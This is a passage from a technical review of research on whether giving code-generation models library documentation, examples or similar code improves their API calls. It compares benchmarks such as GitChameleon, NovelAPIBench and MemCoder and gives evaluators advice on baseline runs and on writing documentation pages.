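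When the search always found the right page, adding documentation raised the small model StarCoder2-3B's rate of valid calls from 41.80% to 87.14%, well above GPT-4o's score without documentation. The metric overstates the benefit because it checks the function's name and arguments, which the added text listed. A program can make a valid call but fail its tests because it passes the wrong values.

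GPT-4o dates from 2024, and newer models may be better at ignoring an irrelevant page. The boundary between rare and common also shifts as models train on more data. The counts miss what a model learned from manuals and tutorials, so they are best used for choosing which functions to test.

### Twelve kits that were meant to be unfamiliar

*Option-GRPO* (Kadam, 2026) presents a method for training a model on an unfamiliar software development kit (SDK), a library that lets programs use a particular product or service. Kadam needed twelve SDKs that the model, Qwen3-32B, did not know. All twelve came out before the model's training cutoff, so their release dates could not show that they were unfamiliar. Kadam therefore tested the model's memory with 200 fill-in-the-blank prompts per SDK, such as "In Daft, the method that filters rows is called ____". The answer had to match the real name.

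Qwen3-32B recalled 10.5% of the names on average and no more than 19.5% for any kit, compared with 91.5% for NumPy. Following earlier work, Kadam treated a kit as unseen if recall was below 25%. By that rule, all twelve kits were unseen for Qwen3-32B, but only three were for GPT-5.5 and two for Claude Opus 4.8. The table gives recall for six of the kits.

| Kit | First release | Qwen3-32B | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.8 |
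|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daft | August 2022 | 19.5% | 48.5% | 44.0% |
| Surya | January 2024 | 10.0% | 21.5% | 18.0% |
| Docling | July 2024 | 8.0% | 46.0% | 50.5% |
| reflexio | October 2024 | 5.5% | 18.0% | 34.5% |
| Tracecat | October 2024 | 6.5% | 22.5% | 20.5% |
| MCP Python | November 2024 | 4.0% | 81.5% | 84.0% |
| Average of all twelve | – | 10.5% | 44.5% | 44.3% |

MCP Python was the newest kit and the one Qwen3-32B knew least, but the two later models know it best. Popularity evidently matters more than age. A release after the cutoff is good evidence that a model doesn't know a library, but an earlier release is weak evidence either way.

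This is a problem for benchmarks that rely on release dates. *To See is Not to Master* (2026) tests models on two libraries first released in 2024, on the grounds that modern training data contains little about them. But of Kadam's eight kits from 2024, GPT-5.5 knew five and Claude Opus 4.8 knew six. The two libraries kept changing in 2025 and 2026, so their newer functions may still be unfamiliar, but confirming this would require testing each model.

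The 25% threshold is a convention. With 200 prompts, a recall near 25% has a margin of error of about six percentage points either way. GPT-5.5's scores on Surya and Tracecat are within that margin of the threshold, so it may meet the threshold on eleven of the twelve kits. Recalling names is also easier than writing programs. Across the kits, Qwen3-32B's recall correlated only loosely with its bare pass rate (0.70, where 1 means the same ranking). For example, the model recalled more of Daft than of Marker, a document-processing kit, but solved fewer of the Daft tasks (34.2%, compared with 43.9% for Marker).

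Kadam also compared prompts with and without added material. Qwen3-32B solved 28.5% of tasks with the bare prompt, 41.3% with retrieved source code (a gain of 12.8 points) and 44.8% with documentation passages (a gain of 16.3 points). After training on each kit with Kadam's method, the model solved 61.4% with the bare prompt and 63.7% with retrieved source code, a gain of 2.3 points. The normalised gain from retrieved source code also fell, from 18% to 6%, so the smaller room for improvement does not explain all of the change.

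This is unusually direct evidence that the gain depends on what a model has learned, because the underlying model and the kits stayed the same. But the training also gave the model practice on similar tasks, so knowledge of the kits may not explain the whole effect. The tests are also fairly weak. Kadam generated them from the kits' type annotations, which state what kind of value each function takes and returns, and about 9% of the trained model's passing solutions gave a different output from the reference solution.

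Kadam tested GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 only on Surya and Tracecat, the two kits that were new to both models, and always with retrieved source code in the prompt. GPT-5.5 solved 55.3% of the Surya tasks and 38.4% of the Tracecat tasks, while Claude Opus 4.8 solved 57.5% and 42.1%. Without runs that left out the retrieved code, we can't tell how much it contributed to these scores.

### Knowing the wrong version

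A model can know a library well and still write code for the wrong version of it. *GitChameleon 2.0* (Misra, Islah and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from Seaborn, a Python charting library. The task asks for a violin plot in version 0.13.0 with its bandwidth, which controls the smoothing, scaled to 1.5. GPT-4o-mini knew the function but used the outdated parameter `bw`, which that version had replaced with `bw_method` and `bw_adjust`.

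The benchmark contains 328 such problems from 26 libraries. Each prompt states the required version, and the tests run with that version installed. Most of the versions date from 2021 to 2023, so they were probably covered in the models' training data. The difficulty is choosing the right interface among several that the models have learned.

GPT-4.1 solved 48.5% of the problems with the bare prompt and 58.5% when a search added three documents. Claude 3.7 Sonnet gained 7.3 points, and the smallest GPT-4.1 model gained 4.0. The search found only about half of the relevant documents, so hand-picked pages might have helped more. But the collection held only 536 documents, all relevant to some problem in the benchmark, and a search of real documentation can go wrong in far more ways.

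Some of these gains are no larger than the variation between settings. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 50.0% without documents and 56.7% with them, but its score without documents was 41.0% when Misra and colleagues allowed more randomness in its answers and averaged ten runs. GPT-4.1's score without documents hardly changed under the same settings, so its ten-point gain is more convincing.

Error messages helped GPT-4.1 even more than documentation did. When the researchers showed it the result of a failed test and let it try again, it solved 63.4%. Part of that gain may come from test messages that reveal the solution. In the Seaborn example, the message includes the names of the two new parameters.

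Every bare prompt in *GitChameleon 2.0* already stated the library version, so the benchmark cannot show whether the version number itself helps. Cipollone, Titov and colleagues (2026) tested this in *LibEvoBench* on 13 models and 29 versions of PyTorch, NumPy and SciPy. They removed one function call from real code and asked the model to restore it, first from the code alone, then with a description of the missing function without its name, and finally with both the description and the version number.

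The description raised accuracy by 10 to 20 points, and adding the version number made almost no difference. For PyTorch functions that had changed between versions, GPT-5.5 chose the right one 89.0% of the time with the description alone and 90.4% with both. For SciPy, the figures were 90.1% and 89.8%.

Cipollone and colleagues conclude that models benefit from documentation but cannot use a version number on its own. The finding about version numbers is well supported for choosing a function. Part of the gain from the description comes from stating the requirement, as in PartialOrderEval, because the code alone often doesn't show what the missing call is for. The benchmark also compares names without running any code.

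Asking for the full signature shows the gap between stable and changing functions more clearly. GPT-5.5 scored 99.0% on the parameters of SciPy functions that had never changed and 80.1% on the parameters of functions that had. The models in this test answered without reasoning first. In a repeat on PyTorch, reasoning improved the scores of three models, but the gap still widened in newer releases.

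A coding agent could inspect the installed library, but Cipollone and colleagues point out that if a model has no information about a change, nothing prompts it to look anything up, especially if the old call still runs. An evaluator who knows that the library has changed can put the new signature in the prompt, so the model doesn't have to detect the change itself.

Tests can miss version errors too. *Beyond Repository Boundaries* (2026) built its benchmark, VersionExec, by running each solution with both the old and new library versions and discarding tasks where it passed with both, because those tasks cannot distinguish between the versions. An evaluator can run the same check on the reference solutions before blaming or crediting the documentation for a model's score.

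### When documentation is worth testing

Running 30 to 50 tasks without added documentation, but with the correct library version installed, is usually enough to decide whether to go further. The evaluator reads each failure and checks whether the right page of documentation would have prevented it. If 40 of 50 tasks pass and 6 of the 10 failures come from wrong calls to the library, documentation can add at most about 12 points, and less if some of those 6 programs contain a second mistake. The table suggests what to do next.

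| Result of the bare run | Next step |
|---|---|
| Nearly every task passes | Skip the test, unless the tool that people will use adds documents anyway and might do harm |
| Most failures are invalid, misused or outdated calls | Add the right page to the failed tasks and run them again |
| Most failures come from requirements that the task left out | Correct the task statement and repeat the bare run |
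| Most failures come from a wrong method | Try domain background or a worked procedure instead of API documentation |

If the right page fixes few of the failed tasks, a search that only sometimes finds that page will not fix more. If it fixes many, the next test should also include the tasks the model solved unaided, because a wrong page can make the model fail them.

Whether a search is good enough depends on four rates. Let b be the pass rate with the bare prompt, r the rate with the right page, w the rate with a wrong page and q the share of tasks for which the search finds the right page. With retrieval, the expected pass rate is qr + (1 − q)w. If r is higher than w, retrieval helps when

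$$q > \frac{b - w}{r - w}$$

The results for StarCoder2-3B on common cloud functions give a rough check of the formula. The model made 84.39% valid calls with the bare prompt and 67.32% when the search was right half the time. If it reached 95% with the right page, it must have reached about 40% with a wrong one. The search would then have to be right 81% of the time to break even, and in the experiment the break-even point was just above 80%. With rare functions, the bare-prompt score b is so low that even a poor search helped.

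The result of a bare run applies only to the model and library version tested. Kadam's twelve kits were all unfamiliar to Qwen3-32B but mostly familiar to GPT-5.5, so the bare run has to be repeated for each new model.

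## Choosing the material: descriptions, parameters, examples and similar code

If most failures in the bare run come from bad library calls, the evaluator must choose what to add to the prompt. The options are parts of a documentation page, such as the signature and the examples, and similar code from the same project. Researchers have compared these materials by adding them one at a time or by deleting them from a complete page. Examples often help most, but in some experiments the example contained the answer to the task.

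### Documentation for four less common libraries

In *When LLMs Meet API Documentation*, Chen and colleagues chose four Python libraries that each appear in fewer than 100,000 code files on GitHub, compared with more than five million for Pandas. Polars handles tables, GeoPandas handles geographical data, Ibis offers one interface to many databases, and Ivy does the same for machine-learning frameworks. The libraries supplied 1,017 APIs, mostly single functions, and each API became one task. The prompt contained the code leading up to a call and the value that the finished code should produce. The model had to write the call, and it passed if the code then produced that value.

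The four models were GPT-4o-mini, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite and the 7- and 32-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5-Coder. Each model attempted the tasks with no documentation, with five pages retrieved by BM25, and with only the right page. The researchers repeated this on 139 Pandas functions. The table shows the average pass rates of the four models. The last three columns compare the retrieved pages with no documentation.

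| Library | Bare | Five retrieved pages | Right page only | Gain (points) | Relative gain | Normalised gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polars | 18.5% | 59.1% | 75.2% | 40.6 | 220% | 50% |
| Ibis | 19.3% | 57.1% | 74.2% | 37.7 | 195% | 47% |
| GeoPandas | 21.6% | 62.5% | 81.3% | 40.9 | 189% | 52% |
| Ivy | 41.4% | 75.7% | 90.8% | 34.4 | 83% | 59% |
| Pandas | 56.3% | 80.0% | 91.0% | 23.8 | 42% | 54% |

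The retrieved documentation pages removed about half of the failures on both Pandas and Polars, so the normalised gains are close. The relative gain is five times as large on Polars, which makes documentation look far more useful for the less common library.

For the larger Qwen model, the retrieved pages turned 44.9% of the tasks from failures into passes and 4.1% from passes into failures. The model solved another 11.8% only when it was given the right page directly, because the search had missed that page. When the right page was among the five retrieved, most of the remaining failures came from choosing the wrong function. In one Polars task that needed `starts_with`, the search also returned `ends_with`, and the model used that instead. It solved the task when given only the right page. A few functions were too complicated even with only the right page. None of the four models could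 use `ewm_std`, which has eight parameters.

### Deleting one part at a time

To find out which part of a page matters, Chen and colleagues deleted the description, the parameter list or the example from every page and reran the search and the models. The table shows the change in pass rate relative to the complete pages. The first three result columns are averages over the four less common libraries.

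| Model | No description | No parameter list | No example | No example (Pandas) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder 32B | 0% | +3% | −58% | −36% |
| GPT-4o-mini | +3% | 0% | −68% | −44% |
| DeepSeek-Coder | −10% | +1% | −75% | −51% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | −7% | 0% | −67% | −43% |

Much of the drop in scores after deleting examples occurred because the right page became harder to find. With examples, BM25 placed the right page among the first five for 72–94% of tasks. Without them, none of the three search methods tested did so for more than 33%. The larger Qwen model's scores on the four libraries fell from 66–82% to 22–39%. When the model received the right page directly, deleting the example lowered its scores less, from 79–90% to 56–84%.

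The parameter list seems useless in this table partly because the researchers counted the function's signature as part of the "description", so a page without the parameter list still gives the parameters' names and order. More generally, deleting one part of a page measures only the effect of information that the other parts don't also provide. An example also gives the function's name and the order of its arguments, which may be why removing the description did little harm.

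The researchers also put deliberate errors in the documentation. When they added a false prefix to the function's name in the example, so that `ivy.add` became `ivy.func_add`, GPT-4o-mini and the smaller Qwen model each lost 37% of their pass rate on the four libraries. With the same error in the text, each lost only 3%. These models evidently followed the example when it conflicted with the text. The larger Qwen model lost 5% from the faulty examples. On Pandas, GPT-4o-mini lost 1%, presumably because it had already learned the real names.

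### When the documentation contains the answer

Chen and colleagues built their tasks from the examples in the documentation. In the `ivy.add` task, for instance, the page in the prompt shows the same two arrays and the call that the model has to write, `ivy.add(x, y)`. This answer leakage means a model can pass by matching the lines and copying the next one.

The researchers did this deliberately, following earlier work that looked for the upper limit of retrieval. BM25 easily finds the right page when the task repeats whole lines from it. Deleting the example also removes the answer, so the losses of 58–75% don't measure how much a model learns from seeing a function in use.

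A follow-up experiment separated the two. Only Ivy had more than 100 functions with multiple examples, so the researchers used its 133 and gave each page an example whose output differed from the task's. They skipped the search and supplied the right page. They also added R1-Qwen-32B, a model that reasons before it answers.

| Model | Bare | Full page | Page without example | Example only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
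| Qwen2.5-Coder 32B | 55.6% | 83.5% | 84.2% | 77.4% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 43.6% | 78.9% | 82.7% | 74.4% |
| DeepSeek-Coder | 40.6% | 69.2% | 79.7% | 61.7% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 44.4% | 66.2% | 78.2% | 62.4% |
| R1-Qwen-32B | 57.9% | 85.0% | 83.5% | 74.4% |

The full documentation page still raised every model's score, by 22 to 35 points. But four of the five models now scored higher when the example was deleted from the page. DeepSeek-Coder gained 10.5 points and the smaller Qwen model gained 12. Deleting the example changed the results of the two 32-billion-parameter models by only one or two tasks in either direction, so the results don't establish that reasoning protects a model from a misleading example.

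Chen and colleagues read the failures and found that models often copied details of the example that did not fit the task. One task needed `ivy.conv1d_transpose(x,filters,2,'SAME')`, but the page's example used a stride of 1 and `'VALID'`. The larger Qwen model changed the stride but kept `'VALID'`. It wrote the correct call after the researchers added four more examples, two with each setting. *SRACG*, which presents a framework for choosing when to retrieve code, lists such "surface-level mimicry" among the common faults of methods that put retrieved examples in the prompt.

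Ivy is an unusually easy library for this test because its functions resemble those of PyTorch and TensorFlow, so a model that learns the right name can often guess the rest. Deleting examples also did the least harm on Ivy in the main experiment. A mismatched example might be more useful for Polars, where models have less relevant knowledge to draw on.

The researchers also had GPT-4o turn each Polars example into a request in ordinary English, from which the models had to write the whole snippet. Retrieved pages raised the average pass rate from 21.4% to 42.7%, even though the search found the right page for only 30.9% of tasks. When the pages had no examples, the pass rate was 27.7%. This drop doesn't settle the matter either, because GPT-4o wrote each request from the same example that the page contained. Descriptions mattered more here than in the code-completion tasks. Without them,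 the search found the right page for only 15.2% of tasks, and the pass rate fell to 32.5%.

### What fresh examples add

In *NovelAPIBench*, Liu, Peng and colleagues (2026) tested each kind of material separately on functions that 20 Python libraries had added or changed since December 2023. Their main test, with the smaller Qwen2.5-Coder model, had 1,670 tasks. They kept a task only if the model failed it three times without documentation and GPT-5-mini could solve it with the complete material. This selection puts the score without documentation close to zero and makes the gains much larger than they would be on an ordinary set of tasks, so the comparison between materials is more informative than the size of the gains.

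| Material in the prompt | Pass rate |
|---|---|
| None | 0.8% |
| Description of how the function works | 3.2% |
| Name | 20.4% |
| Name and parameters | 43.0% |
| Name, parameters and description | 46.9% |
| Source code of the function | 50.0% |
| Usage examples | 67.2% |
| Name, parameters and usage examples | 69.5% |
| All of the above | 71.4% |

The description did little by itself because the model still had to find the function's name. Only 14% of the programs it wrote with the description alone called the right function. Examples gave the model the name and showed how to use the function, and adding all the other material to the examples gained only about four points. Examples also helped more than function names and parameters in all six models the researchers tested, though none of the models was larger than 32 billion parameters.

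These examples were not independent of the tasks either, since GPT-5-mini had them as input when it wrote the tasks. Liu and colleagues therefore generated new examples and repeated the test on the 1,617 tasks that had usable new examples. The score with examples alone fell from 67.8% to 61.0%, still well above the 44.5% with names and parameters. With all the material, the score fell from 70.9% to 65.5%. These drops suggest that the original examples revealed part of the answer, although the new ones may also have been less complete.

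The ranking reversed for functions whose signature had changed. On these, the model scored 8 points lower with fresh examples alone than with names and parameters alone, and adding names and parameters to the examples raised its score by 15 points. An example can easily omit the change. In the image-generation library diffusers, for instance, one function gained an `output_type` parameter and returns a NumPy array unless the caller sets it. A task that needs a PyTorch tensor requires setting that parameter, which an example may not show.

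*When LLMs Lag Behind* (2026) also found that models need exact details. With only a short description of an update, models used the updated function in 74.6% of their programs, and 42.6% of the programs ran. Adding the API documentation raised these figures, neither of which is a pass rate, to 92.9% and 66.4%.

Examples had opposite effects on the smaller Qwen model in the Ivy test and *NovelAPIBench*. Adding a mismatched example to an Ivy page lowered its score by 12 points, while adding fresh examples to names and parameters in *NovelAPIBench* raised it by 21. Differences between the tasks probably explain much of this. The model already solved 78.2% of the Ivy tasks from the page without an example, so an example could add little and could easily mislead it. In *NovelAPIBench*, it scored only 44.5% with names and parameters alone. It also received two or three examples per function there,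 which makes it harder to mistake one use for the only one.

Examples are therefore the most useful material when a small or medium-sized model faces a new function and cannot work out its use from the signature. They are not the most useful when a function has changed or when a library closely resembles one the model knows. Stronger models may also depend less on examples. *Evaluating In-Context Learning of Libraries for Code Generation* (2023) found that GPT-4 learned a new library about as well from descriptions and source code as from demonstrations. None of these experiments tested the strongest models of late 2026.

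*NovelAPIBench* passes a program if it runs and calls the new function in the same way as the reference solution, but does not compare the two programs' final outputs. It can therefore pass a program that misuses the result of a correct call, and fail one that uses the function in another valid way.

### Function names and descriptions in older studies

Some earlier studies supplied only the names of the functions to call. *On the Effectiveness of Large Language Models in Domain-Specific Code Generation* (Gu, Hu and colleagues, 2023) tested GPT-3.5 on completing functions that used three Go libraries for web services and three C++ libraries for games. The bare prompt contained only the signature of the function to write. Other prompts added the names of the library functions in the reference solution, their one-line descriptions, or both. The table shows CodeBLEU scores.

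| Library | Bare | With descriptions | With names | With names and descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gin | 17.7 | 17.8 | 26.7 | 27.0 |
| Prometheus client | 12.2 | 12.3 | 20.5 | 20.8 |
| gRPC-Go | 12.2 | 12.3 | 31.8 | 31.7 |
| Unreal Engine | 10.6 | 10.4 | 18.3 | 18.4 |
| Cocos2d-x | 12.9 | 12.9 | 22.4 | 22.4 |
| bgfx | 8.1 | 8.4 | 11.3 | 11.4 |

Names added 9.6 points on average, and descriptions added 0.1. Most of the descriptions printed in the paper leave out the function's name, which the model needs to write the call. For example, the description of `gin.Context.Abort` is "Prevents pending handlers from being called". The result is consistent with the 3.2% that *NovelAPIBench* reports for descriptions alone.

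The size of the effect is harder to interpret because the list of names came from the reference solution, so it gave the model both the steps to take and names that raise a CodeBLEU score. Gu and colleagues chose CodeBLEU because the functions were difficult to run. In a preliminary trial, none of 200 generated functions passed its tests. The researchers also read a sample of 200 functions generated from the bare prompt and judged 32 correct. Another 52 misused library functions, 79 left out necessary calls, and 37 did something else entirely.

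### Similar code from the same project

Zheng and colleagues compared three kinds of material in DomainCodeBench, their 2024 benchmark of 12 application domains from blockchain to robotics. They tested each on nine open models, including versions of CodeLlama and StarCoder, which are now well out of date. Listing the outside library functions used in the reference solution raised the average CodeBLEU score by about 2 to 4 points, depending on the model. Including the project's own code that the reference solution called raised it by 4 to 6 points. Adding similar code, found by searching elsewhere in the project, raised it by 7 to 13 points.

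They were surprised that similar code did better than the exact list of functions to call, even when that list was combined with the project's own code. They concluded that the models could not use an unfamiliar function from its name but could imitate code that already called it. Their reading of the failures gives this some support. They found too little knowledge of the project in 97% of the outputs they classified and of specialised libraries in 77%, though one output could have several causes.

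But the higher scores don't show that the programs worked. In one of the paper's examples, a Go function should send a blockchain transaction to a contract's address. The model passed the sender's address instead. The rest of the code shown matches the reference, so the program would get a high CodeBLEU score even though it sends the transaction to the wrong place.

*What to Retrieve for Effective Retrieval-Augmented Code Generation?* (Gu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar comparison but scores the programs with tests, on two benchmarks of functions from real projects, RepoExec and CoderEval. The search for similar code had an unfair advantage because it could use the correct solution to find the five closest pieces of code. The table shows pass@1.

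| Material in the prompt | GPT-4o mini, RepoExec | GPT-4o mini, CoderEval | Gemini 1.5 Flash, RepoExec | Gemini 1.5 Flash, CoderEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.6% | 18.3% | 16.9% | 17.4% |
| Similar code | 16.9% | 20.0% | 17.2% | 13.5% |
| Functions that the solution calls | 25.6% | 25.7% | 26.2% | 22.6% |
| Earlier part of the same file | 29.0% | 30.4% | 31.0% | 23.0% |
| Earlier part of the file and functions | 37.8% | 36.5% | 38.6% | 25.2% |
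| All three | 29.9% | 19.6% | 32.7% | 22.2% |

Similar code changed the pass rate by less than two points in three of the four cases and lowered it by four in the other. Adding it to prompts that already contained the file and the list of functions lowered every score, by 3 to 17 points. The list of functions raised scores by 5 to 9 points by itself, although it had helped least in DomainCodeBench. Those gains are an upper limit because the list comes from the solution and so still reveals part of the answer.

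The two studies used different models, tasks and searches, so the scoring method may not explain the whole reversal. Finding out would require scoring the same programs both ways. Until then, a CodeBLEU gain from adding similar code is poor evidence that the generated code works better, and the test results are a reason to leave similar code out of the prompt unless a trial shows that it helps.

### Writing the material

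For a library function, these results favour a short page with an exact signature and a few varied examples. A page for the potential-temperature task might look like this:

```
earthkit.meteo.thermo.array.potential_temperature(t, p)

Computes potential temperature (K) from temperature t (K)
and pressure p (Pa). Temperature comes first, unlike in
MetPy's function of the same name.

potential_temperature(300.0, 90000.0)   # about 309.2

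t = np.array([280.0, 290.0])
p = np.array([85000.0, 95000.0])
potential_temperature(t, p)             # about 293.3 and 294.3
```

The examples show a single value and an array, and neither converts hectopascals to pascals. The model has to make that conversion itself, which is part of what the task tests. An example that called `potential_temperature(temp_k, pressure_hpa * 100)` would contain the answer.

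The following rules apply to other libraries too:

- Give the full name, including the module, and the current signature. If the function has changed, say what changed and show the new parameter in an example.
- Use two or more examples that differ in the settings a model is likely to copy, such as `'SAME'` and `'VALID'`. If there is only one example and it doesn't resemble the tasks, try the page without it as well.
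- Run every example with the library version that the tests use. A wrong name in an example can do more harm than the same mistake in the text.
- Keep the description to a sentence or two, but don't delete it if a search has to find the page from a request in plain English. Say how the function differs from others with similar names.
- Write the page from the library's manual and source code, before looking at the reference solutions or the tests. If the list of functions comes from a solution, report the score as an upper limit.
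- Check whether the tasks came from the documentation's own examples. If they did, replace the examples and run the comparison again, as Liu and colleagues did.

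## Getting the material to the model: hand-picked, retrieved or looked up

The table shows four ways to give the `potential_temperature` page to a model that is about to write `theta`.

| Route | What happens | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-picked | Someone who knows the task pastes the page into the prompt | The model reads the page and still misuses the function |
| Retrieved | A search program compares the task with every page of the manual and adds the top few to the prompt | The search misses the page or returns one about a similar quantity |
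| Always in the prompt | The harness loads a project file at the start of every session, and the file contains the page or its location | The file has to stay short, so it may omit the page, and it takes up space on tasks that don't need it |
| Looked up | The harness lists the available documents with short descriptions, and the agent opens one if it judges it relevant | The agent opens the wrong document or none at all |

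Misuse can happen on every route, so a test with hand-picked material is the natural starting point.

### DocPrompting: choosing the command and using it

Earlier retrieval systems gave the model existing code. DocPrompting retrieved documentation instead, and Zhou and colleagues believed it was the first system to do so effectively. Besides the small Python test that showed the 2.85-point gain in pass@1, they ran a larger one on 9,187 English requests paired with shell commands. The pairs came from a community collection of help pages for 1,879 commands. They put different commands in the training and test sets so the models could not rely on commands from their training examples.

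The search first chose one command's manual, then the ten most relevant paragraphs from it. The table shows how often the output exactly matched the reference command, ignoring user-chosen names. This is stricter than a pass rate because it counts other working commands as wrong.

| Model | Bare | With retrieved paragraphs | Bare, command name given | With paragraphs, command name given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
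| T5 | 0.76% | 9.16% | 12.96% | 22.55% |
| CodeT5 | 2.18% | 9.15% | – | – |
| Codex | 8.94% | 9.29% | 22.44% | 32.43% |

Documentation helped Codex much more with getting a known command's options right than with choosing the command. It added 0.35 points to Codex's score when the model had to choose the command, and 10 points when the researchers supplied the command's name. Even with the retrieved paragraphs, Codex named the right command for only 31% of requests.

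Zhou and colleagues also tried retrieving solved examples. GPT-Neo-1.3B matched 3.12% of the references with the bare prompt, 2.80% with examples and 9.05% with documentation. Every retrieved example used the wrong command, because the test commands did not appear in the training set. Examples can work far better when the collection contains tasks closely related to the one being tested, as later results show.

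### The model has the right page and still fails

*To See is Not to Master* removed the search step from the comparison by giving each model the signature and description of every library function the task needed. Its annotators wrote 169 tasks for ndonnx, an array library, and 187 for numba-cuda, which runs Python code on graphics processors. The tasks require an average of 4.6 library functions for ndonnx and 6.7 for numba-cuda. The table shows pass@1.

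| Model | ndonnx, bare | ndonnx, right documentation | numba-cuda, bare | numba-cuda, right documentation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 15.86% | 30.36% | 8.13% | 13.10% |
| DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B | 20.36% | 38.05% | 10.59% | 17.97% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 23.37% | 52.60% | 16.04% | 24.97% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 27.99% | 48.58% | 35.88% | 44.22% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 27.22% | 37.87% | 29.95% | 39.04% |

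Every model improved, but most still failed more than half of the tasks. In one ndonnx task, the program had to multiply an array by a number. The documentation stated that at least one input must be an ndonnx array and described the function that converts other data. DeepSeek-Coder called `multiply` without converting the input. In another task, it called `where` with one argument, although the signature in the prompt listed three.

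The documentation nearly eliminated invented function names. For the three small models, the share of ndonnx calls that named a nonexistent function fell from 26.3% to 1.6%. But their programs used only 47% of the functions on the task's list. Not every omission is a mistake, since ordinary Python can sometimes do the same job. Still, the models had more trouble combining functions than naming them.

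A small model could solve many of the failed tasks after training. *To See is Not to Master* trained Qwen2.5-Coder 7B on 6,000 synthetic numba-cuda exercises, and the trained model solved 35.61% of the tasks without documentation, 10.6 points more than the untrained model solved with the right documentation. The best models of late 2026 are much stronger than all of these models and may make better use of documentation.

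Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Execution*, ran the same comparison on the same two benchmarks and got different gains. Giving Qwen2.5-Coder 7B the right documentation raised its score from 12.19% to 44.79% on ndonnx, but only from 26.10% to 27.43% on numba-cuda, a gain of 1.3 points compared with 8.9 in the earlier paper.

The two papers sampled answers differently, and the starter code in Li and colleagues' bare prompts often contained hints about GPU programming. Either difference could have changed the baseline. Two larger models, Qwen3-32B and GLM-4-Plus, solved about half of the numba-cuda tasks with the bare prompt. They gained 0.5 and 4.3 points, respectively, from the documentation.

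### What a search misses and what it adds

Searching for the material can lose much of its value, because the search may miss most of the functions a task needs. On the same two libraries, *To See is Not to Master* tested a simple similarity search and two methods that first split the task into smaller steps. The three methods found only 19–23% of the functions needed for the ndonnx tasks and 4–10% of those needed for the numba-cuda tasks.

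With the simple search, Qwen2.5-Coder 7B solved 28.40% of the ndonnx tasks, 5.0 points more than with the bare prompt. The right documentation raised its score by 29.2 points. The other two small models did no better with the search than with the bare prompt, and DeepSeek-Coder's score fell by 5.4 points. Search achieved a much larger share of the possible gain in Chen and colleagues' tests, because each task needed one function and often repeated whole lines from that function's documentation page.

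Search is much harder when a task needs several functions. If a task needs five functions and a search finds each one 80% of the time, independently of the others, it finds all five only 33% of the time. Evaluators should therefore measure how often the search returns everything a task needs, as well as the share of individual pages it finds.

A search can also lower scores when the task needs no library. *To See is Not to Master* left the search on for HumanEval, whose problems use ordinary Python. Qwen2.5-Coder 7B fell from 85.43% to 58.96% with numba-cuda pages in the prompt, and to 69.21% with ndonnx pages. On a problem that involves checking whether a dictionary's keys are all lower case or all upper case, Llama 3.1 8B wrote code for a graphics processor, which failed every test. If a coding assistant searches company documentation on every request, its evaluation should include some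 requests that don't need it.

### Writing guidelines from test results

Li and colleagues argue that a manual tells a model which functions exist but gives it little practice in using them. Their system, MemCoder, adds notes from earlier attempts to the retrieved documentation. It works through the tasks in sequence:

1. A search finds documentation for the current task.
2. MemCoder adds its notes on those functions and on how they work together, along with notes or working code from similar earlier tasks.
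3. The model writes a program, and MemCoder runs the tests.
4. If the program passes, MemCoder saves the code. If it fails, a language model judges which function the program misused and writes a guideline for next time.

In one case, a plain search returned the page for `greater_equal`, but the model passed the function a value that was not an ndonnx array. With MemCoder, the model followed a guideline, based on an earlier failure, to convert raw inputs first.

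Li and colleagues tested five models with three search methods on both libraries. MemCoder raised pass@1 by 18.4 points on average over documentation search alone. The gains ranged from 2.1 points for GLM-4-Plus in one numba-cuda setting to 39.7 for Llama 3.1 8B in another.

These gains require more than better documentation. The system received feedback from the benchmark's own tests, so it learned from the results of earlier tasks before attempting later ones, and it reused passing code from those tasks. Without the notes and code from similar tasks, Llama's numba-cuda score fell from 45.99% to 15.88%, not far above the 6.31% it reached with documentation search alone. The same change lowered GLM-4-Plus's score by only 2.7 points, while removing the notes on individual functions lowered it by 17.6 points.

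The result is relevant to a team that writes tests before code and often solves similar problems, but less so to a user with a single request and no tests. The guidelines also contain errors. The researchers checked 150 of the language model's judgements and guidelines by hand and found about 81% correct.

### From no gain to 45 points

Two other 2026 studies of seven-billion-parameter Qwen models reached opposite results. *KOCO-BENCH* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested Qwen2.5-Coder 7B on functions from real projects built on recent software frameworks. It supplied each framework's documentation, source code and usage examples as a collection that a model could search or train on.

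The model solved 7.5% of the tasks with the bare prompt and 7.4% with retrieved material. Two ways of training it on the collection each gave 6.5%. kNN-LM, which looks up similar passages while the model is writing, gave 6.0%. Two methods designed for code completion also did no better than the bare prompt.

*DomAgent* (Wang, Parthasarathy and colleagues, 2026) reports the opposite for truck software. The tasks call for code that reads or writes signals on the network connecting a truck's electronic components. One asks for a Python function that reads the overspeed warning and translates its value into the company's standard codes. Qwen2.5-7B solved 39.6% of the tasks without retrieval, 70.9% with documentation, 84.6% with retrieved solutions to similar tasks, and 91.0% with both. After further training to search and discard irrelevant results, it solved 96.6%.

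The table shows these results alongside those for ndonnx, numba-cuda and DS-1000, a benchmark of data-science problems on which Wang and colleagues tested the same methods.

| Tasks | Material | Without | With | Gain (points) | Normalised gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KOCO-BENCH | Retrieved from the collection | 7.5% | 7.4% | −0.1 | −0.1% |
| numba-cuda | Retrieved documentation | 16.04% | 16.68% | 0.6 | 0.8% |
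| numba-cuda | Right documentation | 16.04% | 24.97% | 8.9 | 10.6% |
| ndonnx | Retrieved documentation | 23.37% | 28.40% | 5.0 | 6.6% |
| ndonnx | Right documentation | 23.37% | 52.60% | 29.2 | 38.1% |
| DS-1000 | Retrieved documentation | 29.3% | 31.4% | 2.1 | 3.0% |
| DS-1000 | Retrieved cases | 29.3% | 34.8% | 5.5 | 7.8% |
| Truck signals | Retrieved documentation | 39.62% | 70.89% | 31.3 | 51.8% |
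| Truck signals | Retrieved cases | 39.62% | 84.57% | 45.0 | 74.4% |

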